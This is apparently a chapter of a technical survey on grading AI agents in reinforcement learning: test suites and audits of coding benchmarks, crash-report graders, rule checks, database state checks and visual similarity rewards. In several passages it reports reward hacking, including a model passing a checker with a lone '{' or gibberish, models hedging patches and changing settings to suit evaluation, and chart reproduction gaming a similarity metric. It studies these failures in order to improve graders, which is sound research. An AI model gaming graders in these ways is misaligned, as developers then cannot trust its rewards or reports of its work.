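A stable test can still be wrong in the same way every time. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, systematic false passes caused the lasting damage. Xiaomi looks for these errors by having a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent, the auditor, then receives one workspace containing the task description, the tests, the reference patch, and the patch, test output and full conversation log from all four attempts. It first writes down what a correct solution requires and checks whether the tests cover those requirements. Then it judges each attempt against the description and compares its judgement with the reward.

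Suppose three attempts at the expense-sharing task hand out all the leftover cents, while a fourth never hands out more than one. All four pass the weak test and earn a reward of 1. An auditor that has written the requirement "shares must add up for any bill" should notice that the fourth patch loses a cent on €200 and flag a possible false pass. If a correct patch had failed, the auditor would flag a possible false fail, which might be due to an overly strict test or a fault in running it. Xiaomi treats these flags as reasons to review a task rather than as final verdicts.

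If 10% of rollouts exploit a gap in the tests, there is only a 34% chance that any of four attempts will do so. Liu and colleagues therefore have a model write bad patches instead of waiting for one to turn up. Their judge, Qwen3.8-27B, uses the task description to write plausible but wrong patches, such as a fix that covers only the reported case. It also writes correct patches that differ from the reference. It then runs both kinds through the same scorer that sets the reward in training. If a wrong patch passes, the tests are too loose, and if a correct one fails, they are too restrictive.

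They applied this to the 17,861 tasks that had passed the standard check, with these results:

| Verdict | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 28.1% | 21.8% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 8.0% | 23.1% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Tests miss the point of the description | 0.8% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Reference patch does not fully fix the problem | 2.7% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
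| Task kept, some with a rewritten description | 59.3% | 33.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |

One of the loosest tests comes from Pillow, an image library. The bug report described a crash when a function inverted the colours of black-and-white images. The only test that decided the reward called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. At the other extreme, one test was for a command-line program whose help text left out an option. The judge added the option to the printed text, as the bug report asked, but the test rejected the change because it also required the help function to return the text.

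Scale-SWE has the highest share of loose tests, even though its builders had a model write each description from the tests, which makes unstated requirements less likely. Among the tasks kept, Liu and colleagues had to rewrite only 11.8% of Scale-SWE's descriptions, compared with 26.6% of SWE-rebench V2's. But even when a description mentions everything the tests check, the tests can still accept work that ignores half of the description.

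The 30.0% is the share of tasks where at least one wrong patch passes the tests. It can't be used as the false-pass rate *a*, which also depends on how often the model in training writes such a patch. It could underestimate how many tasks have loose tests, because the judge may have failed to find a wrong patch that passes. It also relies on one model's classification of which patches are wrong. When Liu and colleagues later used the same model to strengthen the loose tests, it reclassified 5.3% of them as not weak.

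### Training on stronger tests

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on errors in agentic graders, and Liu and colleagues' next experiment fills part of that gap. They gave an agent the description, the reference patch and copies of the loose tests, and asked it to tighten them. Every new check had to follow from the description or from the project's established public behaviour, which ruled out checks on internal functions or on the exact wording of the reference patch. One original test read `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`. Its author probably meant to check that a list had one entry, but the second argument of `assertTrue` is only an error message, so the test accepted any list that wasn't empty. The agent replaced it with a check on the list's exact contents.

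The agent strengthened 4,909 of 5,351 test suites. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the run with stronger tests reached 59.1% after 200 updates, while the run with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350.

Training progress looked better under the original tests, even though they were the worse grader. By update 250, the model had solved 40.9% of tasks in all eight rollouts of a group under the original tests, compared with 29.0% under the stronger ones. A developer watching only the training reward would therefore have preferred the original tests.

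Most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons rest on one run each, and they estimate that runs of the same recipe usually differ by about two points, so the 3.6-point gap is encouraging but not conclusive. They also accepted a strengthened test suite if the reference patch passed it and the original buggy code failed it, but the loose tests had already met that standard. They later required the new tests to reject a specific shortcut that the old ones accepted, but they have tried this on only 20 tasks.

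These results don't mean that a developer can leave test writing to agents. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* asks agents to write important tests that are missing from a real project, and the top models scored under 45%. Liu and colleagues' agent had an easier job because it started from existing tests and could see a working fix. Still, Xiaomi already has agents generate tests for some tasks, such as those based on its employees' requests.

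### Telling one crash from another

Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks need a more specific test. The agent receives a project's source code, a compiled program and a description of one known vulnerability, and must construct an input that triggers that vulnerability. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a grader that accepted any crash would also reward the agent for triggering the wrong bug.

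The CyberGym benchmark runs the input on the program before and after the official fix, and accepts it if only the older version crashes. This is the same logic as a fail-to-pass test, and it works only if the fix is complete and nothing else has changed. If the fix is incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the grader rejects it. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also cause or prevent a crash. Xiaomi also ruled out a model judge, because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

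Xiaomi's grader compares crash reports instead. Its programs include a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors and reports each error's type and the chain of function calls that led to it. The grader accepts an input only if the error type and the innermost function in the chain that belongs to the project both match the original report for the vulnerability. If the target is a heap buffer overflow in a function called `read_header`, the grader rejects an input that causes the same error in `read_footer`. Xiaomi takes the task description from the same report, so the agent has the error type and function it must reproduce.

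The comparison takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same report, but it only approximates whether two crashes have the same cause. It would treat two different bugs of the same type in one function as identical. It would also wrongly fail an input that triggers the right bug but makes the program crash in a different function.

### What the benchmark audits measured

The best-known figures on faulty tests come from benchmarks, and they depend heavily on how the auditors chose their tasks.

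| Task set | Tasks examined | How the auditors chose them | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249 tasks, 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
| Three training sets | All 17,861 | They had passed the standard check | 52.5% for their tests, 5.2% for their reference patch |

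OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026, it audited 138 of those 500 and still found faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description, so any solution without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

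The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The overall rate is at least that high, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which may have the same faults. Choosing tasks that a strong model fails works well for finding overly strict tests but poorly for finding weak ones, because a weak test makes a task easier to pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents examined each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision, with 200 tasks judged broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are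 broken. The largest disagreement was over weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group did the same review on the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post reporting an independent audit of the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That range covers ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests, so it is compatible with OpenAI's higher estimate, which includes more kinds of problems.

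The best models must have passed some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's reviewers called broken, because OpenAI reports that these models had reached 80.3% and that its reviewers called 27% to 34% of the tasks broken. Weak tests can explain part of this, and memory may explain some of the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

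Scale Labs, which built SWE-Bench Pro, revised it rather than retiring it. It released a second version on 22 September 2026, describing it as cleaner and harder to game, and acknowledged that benchmarks built on open-source GitHub issues have real limitations. Scores on the new version are much higher. Liu and colleagues' trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of the first version and 59.7% of the second. Before training, the same model solved 25.0% and 37.9%. The increase could come from fewer false fails or from easier tasks.

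These benchmark percentages can't serve as error rates for a training set, because they count tasks rather than rollouts and come from collections that people had already checked by hand. Faults also have different consequences in training. A test so strict that every rollout fails only wastes computing, but if one rollout in 16 passes because the model remembers the original project's function name, training rewards recall over debugging. Weak tests are more dangerous than their small share in the benchmark audits suggests. Liu and colleagues found far more of them by deliberately writing wrong patches, a method that neither of OpenAI's audits describes.

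Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A developer choosing a training set needs much the same information about each task.

### What passing tests leave out

Even accurate tests give an ugly patch the same reward as an elegant one. An agent might fix `split` by rewriting the whole file, keeping a copy of the old function in case something still uses it, and adding a rounding option nobody requested. It would get the same reward as an agent that fixed the function by changing two lines.

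Training can push a model towards such oversized patches. Xiaomi reviewed patches from a project maintainer's point of view and found that models trained on test results alone increasingly hedged. They added code for compatibility problems that might not exist, exposed more functions than necessary, hid errors instead of reporting them, loosened input checks, and changed settings to suit the evaluation. An agent that can't see the tests has a reason to do this, because code that tolerates almost anything is more likely to meet requirements the agent doesn't know about. Adding a grader that ranked the passing rollouts by quality led to smaller patches that kept to the request. Xiaomi gives no counts, so it isn't clear how common these patterns were.

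Tests also miss what the user wanted but did not say. The person who reported the missing cent might have wanted whoever paid the bill to absorb it. If neither the report nor the documentation mentions this, a fair test can't require it, and an agent that asked the user would get no more reward than one that guessed.

### What tests cost to run

Every rollout's container needs processor time and memory. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gave each task 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's run, or about 17,000 rollouts per update. Running all of them at once with 8 cores each would take about 136,000 cores. Xiaomi put the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model at $2.6 million. Grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or about $330,000, which includes model-based graders as well as tests.

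Checking the tasks beforehand takes more compute. Four trial attempts, each as long as one of Xiaomi's training rollouts, would use roughly half a million tokens per task, not counting the tokens the auditor needs to read them.

Sharing hardware reduces costs. Liu and colleagues ran 252 containers at once on the spare capacity of the same eight-GPU machine that trained the model, by allocating the containers more resources in total than the machine had. But running too many containers at once can cause errors. While strengthening tests, the team found 136 tasks whose original tests no longer gave the expected results on the known bug and the known fix. When they retried a sample of these tasks with fewer containers running at once, about one in five worked normally.

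## Grading symbolic, tool-use and web tasks with rule checks

Many agent tasks, such as solving a puzzle, looking up a price or changing a customer's order, end in an answer or a changed record instead of code that can be tested. A rule check can grade these tasks by comparing the result with a fixed condition. It usually runs in a fraction of a second and gives identical results the same grade, so its errors are systematic.

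### Exact and equivalent answers

The simplest rule check compares the agent's answer with a stored one. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, a catalogue of environments for training and testing models, lists exact matching for a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions and numeric matching for competition mathematics. Exact matching suits multiple choice because the answer is a single letter. The same formula can be written in many ways, so better mathematics checkers parse both answers as formulas and test whether they are equal, though they still reject many correct answers.

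In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this for three widely used checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected two model answers to each problem, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 answers. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). The table gives the checkers' false-fail rates on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including its answers to a fifth set, which contains general science questions.

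| Problem set | Verl checker (mostly compares text) | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepscaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

At least 98% of the answers that each checker accepted were correct, so false passes were rare. The false fails included an angle given as 45° when the stored answer was π/4, and *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)/24 when the stored answer used the binomial symbol for the same quantity. Checkers also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A false-fail rate measured before training may therefore rise as the model improves.

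To see whether these errors matter, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR. With the Hugging Face checker alone, its best average across six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0. When a 1.5-billion-parameter language model re-examined every answer the checker rejected, the best average rose to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. On the science questions, where the checker rejected about half of correct answers, adding a different model raised the score on a held-out science test from 41.4 to 45.0. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

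Rechecking rejected answers can only turn fails into passes, so it lowers the false-fail rate but may raise the false-pass rate. Huang and colleagues saw this happen when they fine-tuned the small model to check answers. On labelled examples, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recovered, out of those the rule check had missed, from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 updates, the model in training learned to pass the checker by outputting a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. Its reward rose sharply while its real accuracy fell, and its best score was only 55.6. On Skywork-OR1, combining the rule check with the fine-tuned checker scored 55.5, against 58.7 for the rule check alone.

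Huang and colleagues then tried such tricks on many checkers, using 471 problems. The fine-tuned checker accepted empty symbols as answers 29.5% of the time, and the original checker accepted them 23.6% of the time. The model in training had never exploited the original checker's weakness, perhaps because it was too weak to find the trick. xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted only 0.2%. In a training run with xVerify-3B as the second checker, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given.

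A developer can also prevent many false fails by stating the required form in the task. For example, if the question asks for an angle in radians, the checker can fairly reject 45°.

### Finding the answer and checking its format

Code has to find the answer in a response before it can compare it. For example, the training library Oumi has a reward function for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The function looks for an equation between two answer tags, but only on the last line of the response. If an agent gives a correct equation and then adds a closing sentence on a new line, the function finds no answer.

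A schema check tests whether structured output has the required fields and data types. For example, it might require a change-of-address request to contain a whole-number order ID, a street, a city and a postcode. This catches a missing postcode but accepts a complete address in the wrong city, so the grader still has to check that the values are correct.

Some developers give separate credit for format. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and mathematics problems and check the answers. The training runs gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct formatting. If all eight rollouts of a puzzle are wrong but four are properly formatted, those four get an advantage of +0.1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would raise it to +1, the same as a correct answer gets when half the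 group is right. Once every rollout is properly formatted, the bonus no longer affects the advantages. The bonus also made the reward jump early in training, so Stojanovski and colleagues reported accuracy separately.

### Puzzles with more than one solution

Suppose an agent must schedule talks by Ana, Ben and Carla at 9, 10 and 11 o'clock. Ana must speak before Ben, and Carla can't speak first. Two orders are valid: Ana, Ben, Carla; and Ana, Carla, Ben.

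A grader that stores only the first order rejects the second. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct but three use the second order, those three get an advantage of −0.625 and the other five get +0.375. Training then pushes the model away from a correct answer. If the program that stored the answers always picked the alphabetically first solution, the model could learn to pick it too.

A constraint checker tests the clues instead:

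```python
def check(order):
    return (sorted(order) == ["Ana", "Ben", "Carla"]
            and order.index("Ana") < order.index("Ben")
            and order[0] != "Carla")
```

The checker accepts both solutions and rejects the other four orders. The first condition, that each person speaks exactly once, is easy to forget because the puzzle never states it. Without this condition, the checker would accept a schedule that leaves Carla out. A constraint checker is safer than a stored answer only if its constraints are complete, so developers should test the checker on answers that break each rule, including the unstated ones.

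The puzzle is also too small for training, since a random order passes one time in three. Stojanovski and colleagues chose tasks with many possible answers, partly to make guessing and other shortcuts less effective. Reasoning Gym's documentation lists Countdown and Rubik's Cube as tasks that need a checking procedure because they have many correct solutions.

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Some of the 400 puzzle and problem generators in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) take advantage of this. The Sudoku generator fills in a valid grid and then hides some of the cells. The grader checks the agent's grid against the rules of Sudoku, so nobody has to write a Sudoku solver. For calculus, the generator picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the grader never has to work out an integral. For other tasks, such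 as sorting a list, the grader runs a program that solves the problem and compares the model's answer with the program's. If the task is to find the shortest route instead of any valid one, the grader also needs to know the shortest possible length. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to pictures. Its 520 generators draw each image from data the program already holds, so rules can check answers about what the image shows.

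Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was no longer improving much from its earlier training. Training it on their 400 generators raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training used more than three times as much compute and raised the average by 0.49 points. The generators also made problems harder once the model solved 90% of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checkers, but it shows that training on problems with purely rule-based rewards can improve a model on tests it did not train on.

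The results with Reasoning Gym are more mixed. Training on its mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 45.1% to 46.2%. As Gupta and Joshi's review showed, even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score, so the Qwen result is weak evidence that accurate checking caused the gain.

### Checking which tools the agent called

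A tool-call check reads the log of a rollout to see whether the agent made the required calls, avoided forbidden ones, and made them in the right order. It is most useful when a required step doesn't change the final result. For example, a shop may require staff to confirm a customer's identity before changing an address. If the confirmation only reads data, the database looks the same whether or not the agent did it, so the grader has to check the log.

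Requiring a whole sequence of calls causes a grader to fail correct runs. Suppose the task's writer looked up order 17 by its number, and the grader requires the same call. An agent that found order 17 by listing all the customer's orders would fail, although it got the same information. Exact matching of arguments adds more errors, as in OpenAI's example of a grader that rejects 1 because the reference has 1.0. A developer should therefore check only for calls that the instructions or the shop's policy require. Forbidding calls is usually safer. For example, an agent never needs to issue a refund to change an address.

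The log also has to include what each tool returned. A call to change the address may fail because the postcode is invalid, and a grader that only checks for the call would still count the change as done.

### Changing the delivery address of order 17

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address of order 17 to 8 Mill Lane, Leeds. The shop stores addresses in one table and orders in another, and each order points to an entry in the address table. Orders 12, 17 and 21 all point to the customer's old address. Order 12 arrived last month, and order 21 hasn't shipped yet.

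The agent must change the delivery address of order 17 to 8 Mill Lane. The order's items, price and status must stay the same, and so must all other orders. The agent must keep the customer's saved addresses but may add one.

The developer solves the task once by typing in the new address, which adds an entry to the address table, and records the changes. The table compares three possible graders on four rollouts.

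| What the agent does | Checks only order 17's address | Requires the recorded changes exactly | Compares the meaning of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the new address into order 17 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Selects 8 Mill Lane from the customer's saved addresses | Pass | False fail | Pass |
| Edits the old saved address, which also changes orders 12 and 21 | False pass | Fail | Fail |
| Changes order 17 correctly but also cancels order 21 | False pass | Fail | Fail |

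The second rollout is correct, but order 17 points to a different row than in the developer's solution because the right address entry already existed and the agent didn't create a new one. The third rollout looks right on the page for order 17, but it sends order 21 to the wrong place and falsifies the history of order 12.

The last grader in the table follows each order's link to its address and compares the text:

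```python
def check(before, after):
    expected = orders(before)
    expected[17]["address"] = "8 Mill Lane, Leeds"
    return (orders(after) == expected
            and addresses(after) >= addresses(before))
```

Here `orders` returns every order with its items, price, status and full address, and `addresses` returns the set of saved addresses. The last line checks that no old address is missing. A complete version would also compare the shop's other tables, but skip fields such as the time of the last edit, which changes every time the task is done correctly.

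This code treats any change as an error unless the developer has allowed it. Listing forbidden changes instead would miss any that nobody thought of. The code will wrongly fail some correct runs at first, but the developer can find these cases by running several correct routes and looking at what differs. False fails are usually better than false passes, because the lasting damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments came from systematic false passes.

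### Generating state checks automatically

Writing a check like this for every task is slow, so *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write the checks. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a reward function. One agent writes scripts that set up the starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent writes the reward function from the task description and can inspect both states, but not the scripts that made them. The jobs are split because a single agent doing both tended to write reward functions that checked its own construction steps instead of the task.

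The system accepts a task only if both scripts run, the reward function scores the starting state 0 and the finished state 1, and the function avoids a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as giving credit because a file exists without checking its contents. If the agents can't meet these conditions within five rounds, the system drops the task.

The requirement that the starting state earn 0 is useful because the reward functions can give partial credit. In the order example, "all other orders are unchanged" is true before the agent does anything, so if it were worth points, an agent that did nothing would earn them. The grader must instead take credit away when an agent breaks such a condition.

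Scoring the starting and finished states has much the same weakness as running a software test on the buggy code and the reference patch. It doesn't show whether the reward function would correctly score the many other states an agent might produce. A reward function that checked only order 17's address would score both states correctly and still accept the agent that cancelled order 21. Wang and colleagues therefore added two filters. A panel of language models voted out about 3,100 tasks, and the researchers removed another 1,278 that seemed impossible or trivially easy based on trial attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together the filters removed about 12% of the tasks, leaving 32,112.

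Wang and colleagues briefly trained two models to imitate successful attempts by Claude, then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. The smaller model scored about 53% after the imitation stage, so its gain came from reinforcement learning. The models gained less on WebArena, a set of website tasks outside the training data, where their scores rose by 3.7 and 2.0 points. The largest runs used only one random seed each.

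During training, the model also learned to combine several actions in one turn, which shortened its rollouts by 33% to 45%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the step limit, because rollouts that ran out of steps earned less. The same pressure to use fewer steps could make a weak state check more harmful. If the grader accepts both editing the saved address and changing order 17 alone, and editing the saved address takes fewer steps, training will tend to favour that edit even though it damages the other orders.

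### What Microsoft repaired in Echoverse

*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) describes a set of imitation applications built at Microsoft Research, including email, banking and a site for booking places to stay. Each rollout gets its own copy of the application's database. For a task that changes something, the grader lists the differences between the database before and after, and a language model decides whether they include the required change. For a question, the model compares the agent's answer with one taken from the database, so it can accept $288 for $287.62. The grader therefore combines a rule check with a judge model that has a narrow job. The judge isn't given the screenshots or the agent's account of its work, so an agent can't earn credit by claiming a booking it never made.

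The judge's instructions allow extra changes as long as the required one is present. An agent that stars an email while marking it as read therefore doesn't fail, but the agent that changed order 17 and cancelled order 21 would also pass. A score of 1 means all required changes are present, and 0 means none are present or the changes are completely wrong. The instructions don't specify a score for an agent that makes only one of two required changes.

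A list of differences can also leave out information the judge needs. If an agent selected an address already in the table, the list would show only that order 17 now pointed to, say, address 6. Unless the reference included that number, the judge couldn't tell whether address 6 was 8 Mill Lane.

In Echoverse's best-known result, repairing the booking site raised the score of a model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%. Pandya and colleagues identify the fault as the application's control for setting the number of guests, which did not work properly for agents. Fixing it raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. They report no fault in that site's grader.

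The grader also changed, because its reference answers come from the repaired database. The repair made new tasks possible, and Pandya and colleagues tested each model on the version of the site it had trained on, so some of the increase may come from the difference between the tests. They didn't measure the effect of the grader alone, and they argue that the design makes such a comparison meaningless. The model also learned by imitating demonstrations that the grader had accepted, not by reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence for checking that a task is possible before training on it, but it doesn't show how much a better grader helps.

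Another repair, in Echoverse's team messaging application, did involve the grader. It no longer matched the data, and only 34% of tasks could be graded. Realigning the grader with the data raised the share to 99%. The order 17 check could break in the same way if someone reloaded the shop's data and the order numbers changed.

Pandya and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on five of the applications. After training, the agent solved 68.0% of 125 held-out tasks, up from 58.8%, a gain of about 12 tasks. The training reward also included a model's score based on screenshots after each step, so the gain can't be attributed to the database check alone.

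### What rule checks miss

Rule checks can't judge quality unless someone has reduced it to a condition. If the customer also asks for a note to the courier, a rule can confirm that the note exists and mentions the side gate, but not that a courier would understand it. Rule checks also can't determine whether the finished page is readable, which takes visual grading.

These checks don't test whether the agent had good reasons for its answer or action either. An agent that guesses a valid schedule for the three talks earns the same reward as one that works through the clues. An agent that changes order 17 without checking whether the person asking is the customer leaves the same record as one that checks first.

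Comparing the first and last states also doesn't show what happened in between. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that ends in the same state. Suppose an agent cancels order 17 by mistake, restores it and then changes the address. If restoring the order puts every field back, the final database is correct. But the shop may have emailed the customer about the cancellation, and a grader will detect that only if the environment keeps a copy of outgoing messages and the developer included them in the comparison.

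## Grading web pages and screens by their appearance

A database check can confirm that a swimming pool's website records bookings correctly, but not that visitors can read the page. A visual grader can check readability because it inspects an image of the page. Developers use visual graders for three kinds of task. If an agent has to reproduce a designer's drawing of a booking page, the grader compares an image of the agent's page with the drawing. If the agent has to design a new page from a written request, the grader has to judge quality without a target image. If the agent has to book a lane on the existing site, the grader checks the agent's screenshots for evidence that the booking succeeded.

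### Rendering and capture

To grade a page that an agent has written, the grader opens the code in a browser and takes a screenshot. All rollouts of a task need the same browser, fonts, window size and waiting time before the screenshot. Otherwise, differences in score may come from this setup instead of the agent's work.

Live websites are harder to keep constant. For example, a shop's homepage may show different products on each visit (*WebGym*; Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026). *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) stores a site's responses and replays them, so the pages look the same each time but still react to clicks.

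A single screenshot shows only what fits in the window when the page first loads. Other kinds of capture reveal more.

| Capture | What it adds | A fault it could reveal on the pool's page |
|---|---|---|
| One still image | The opening view | The heading covers part of the timetable |
| Scrolled images | Content further down | The price list runs off the edge |
| Images after clicks | Menus, forms and later pages | The booking form opens behind the timetable |
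| Video | Movement and timing | The calendar flickers when the month changes |

One tall image of the whole page may not be enough. If the page is 6,000 pixels tall and the judge model shrinks it to 1,500, text that was 16 pixels high becomes 4 pixels high and is probably unreadable. Eight images, each 800 pixels tall, would keep the text legible. But aesthetic design makes up 13% of the tasks in Xiaomi's run, or about 3,300 rollouts per update, so with eight images per rollout the judge would have to process about 26,000 images per update.

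*ReLook* (2025), a method for training web-coding agents on a vision model's scores, gives zero reward when the required screenshots are invalid, so an agent can't earn credit for code that fails to render. The grader should still retry a blank page, because otherwise it would fail working code when the browser crashes.

### Reproducing a given design

The simplest similarity measure counts matching pixels. Suppose the designer's image of the pool's page is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. It has a timetable with 25 black lines, each 800 pixels long and 2 pixels thick, and a blue "Book" button 120 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall. One agent builds the complete page but places everything 2 pixels too low. Another gets every position right but leaves out the button. If we ignore the text, the two pages score as follows.

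| | Everything 2 pixels too low | Button missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that differ | 80,480 | 4,800 |
| Pixels that match | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Blocks present (timetable and button) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each misplaced line puts 1,600 black pixels where the target is white and leaves 1,600 white pixels where the target is black. The 25 lines produce 80,000 wrong pixels, and the edges of the misplaced button add 480. On the other page, only the pixels in the missing button's area are wrong. If these two rollouts formed a group, the page without a button would get an advantage of +0.04 and the complete page −0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into +1 and −1, so training would strongly favour the page without a button, even though nobody can book on it.

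Other measures tolerate small shifts better, but they can miss details. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. *Robust-U1* (2026) uses it to train a model that restores damaged images. SSIM still compares patches at the same position, so moving a thin line can lower the score. Similar pixels also don't guarantee that the content is right, so *Robust-U1* adds a reward based on CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers representing its content. For two such lists *u* and *v*, the similarity is

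$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. *VisRefiner* (2026) uses CLIP similarity when an agent revises a page to match a target screenshot. One part of its reward is 1 if the revision looks more like the target than the previous version did, and 0 otherwise.

A high similarity score of this kind doesn't guarantee a correct copy. *Visual-ERM* (2026) describes a chart that scored above 0.99 on similarity computed with DINO, another image network, although its colour scale, bubble positions and vertical axis were wrong. When its developers trained models to reproduce charts, the models stopped improving if the reward was based on DINO or on comparing text, which they attribute to reward hacking. Models trained with their own reward model, which lists the differences between two images, kept improving and made the largest gains on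 charts and tables. The developers designed this comparison themselves, so it may favour their method.

*IR4RL* (2026) trains a model to reproduce scientific figures and compares them patch by patch. It computes the earth mover's distance *d*, the lowest total cost of matching the patches of one image to those of the other, and converts it into a reward:

$$S = 2\tanh(-d) + 1$$

Identical images have *d* = 0 and score 1. A distance of 0.55 gives a score of about 0, and the score approaches −1 as the distance grows. A blank or malformed image also scores −1. A small shift may lower the score only slightly, because a patch can match one in a different place.

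A grader can also measure parts of the page separately. *ScreenCoder* (2025) evaluates pages on matching blocks, text similarity, position, colour and CLIP similarity. A developer who uses such measures as a reward can penalise a missing button much more than a 2-pixel shift. The right weights depend on the task. On a chart where 10 pixels represent €1 million, placing the top of a bar 2 pixels too low misstates the figure by €200,000.

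A vision model can also make the comparison. *Code2World* (2026) trains a model to predict the next screen of an Android app by writing it as HTML, and instructs a vision model to act as a strict similarity metric for layout, position and size. The predicted screens contain grey placeholders instead of photographs. A pixel comparison would count every placeholder as an error, but the vision model's prompt explains them. For reproduction tasks, Xiaomi relies mainly on similarity metrics and adds a model's assessment of the whole image.

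### Judging a design without a target

If the task is only to build "a friendly booking page" for a family swimming pool, there is no target image to compare the result with, and two excellent pages may have almost no pixels in common. Rules can detect text that overflows its box, but they can't assess whether the timetable is easy to find or the colours suit a family pool, so the grader needs a judge model.

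In *MiMo-V2.6*, the pointwise rubrics cover basic visual quality and whether the page works. Once Xiaomi has settled these rubrics, the judge also compares the rendered pages in a group and picks out those that are clearly stronger or weaker.

The following invented scoring rule combines the two parts. A page earns 1 if it meets the pointwise rubric and 0 if it doesn't. Among the pages that pass, the judge adds 0.2 to a clearly stronger one and subtracts 0.2 from a clearly weaker one.

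| Group of four pages | Pointwise rewards | Rewards after comparison | Final advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2, 1, 1, 0.8 | +0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 |
| One is broken | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1, 0.8, 0 | +0.45, +0.25, +0.05, −0.75 |

The model needs the comparison to learn anything from the first group, and the rubric guards against an attractive page that doesn't work winning in the second. Settling the rubric first also gives the developer a fixed standard before adding a comparison whose standard changes from group to group.

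Judging a group of pages together takes fewer calls to the judge than comparing them in pairs. Sixteen pages make 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders. A joint comparison needs only one call, but the judge has to process 16 designs at once.

Both of Xiaomi's models improved overall on the company's internal visual coding benchmark during training. The same run also trained them on coding and other tasks, so the improvement doesn't show how much the visual grading contributed.

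### How often judges agree with people

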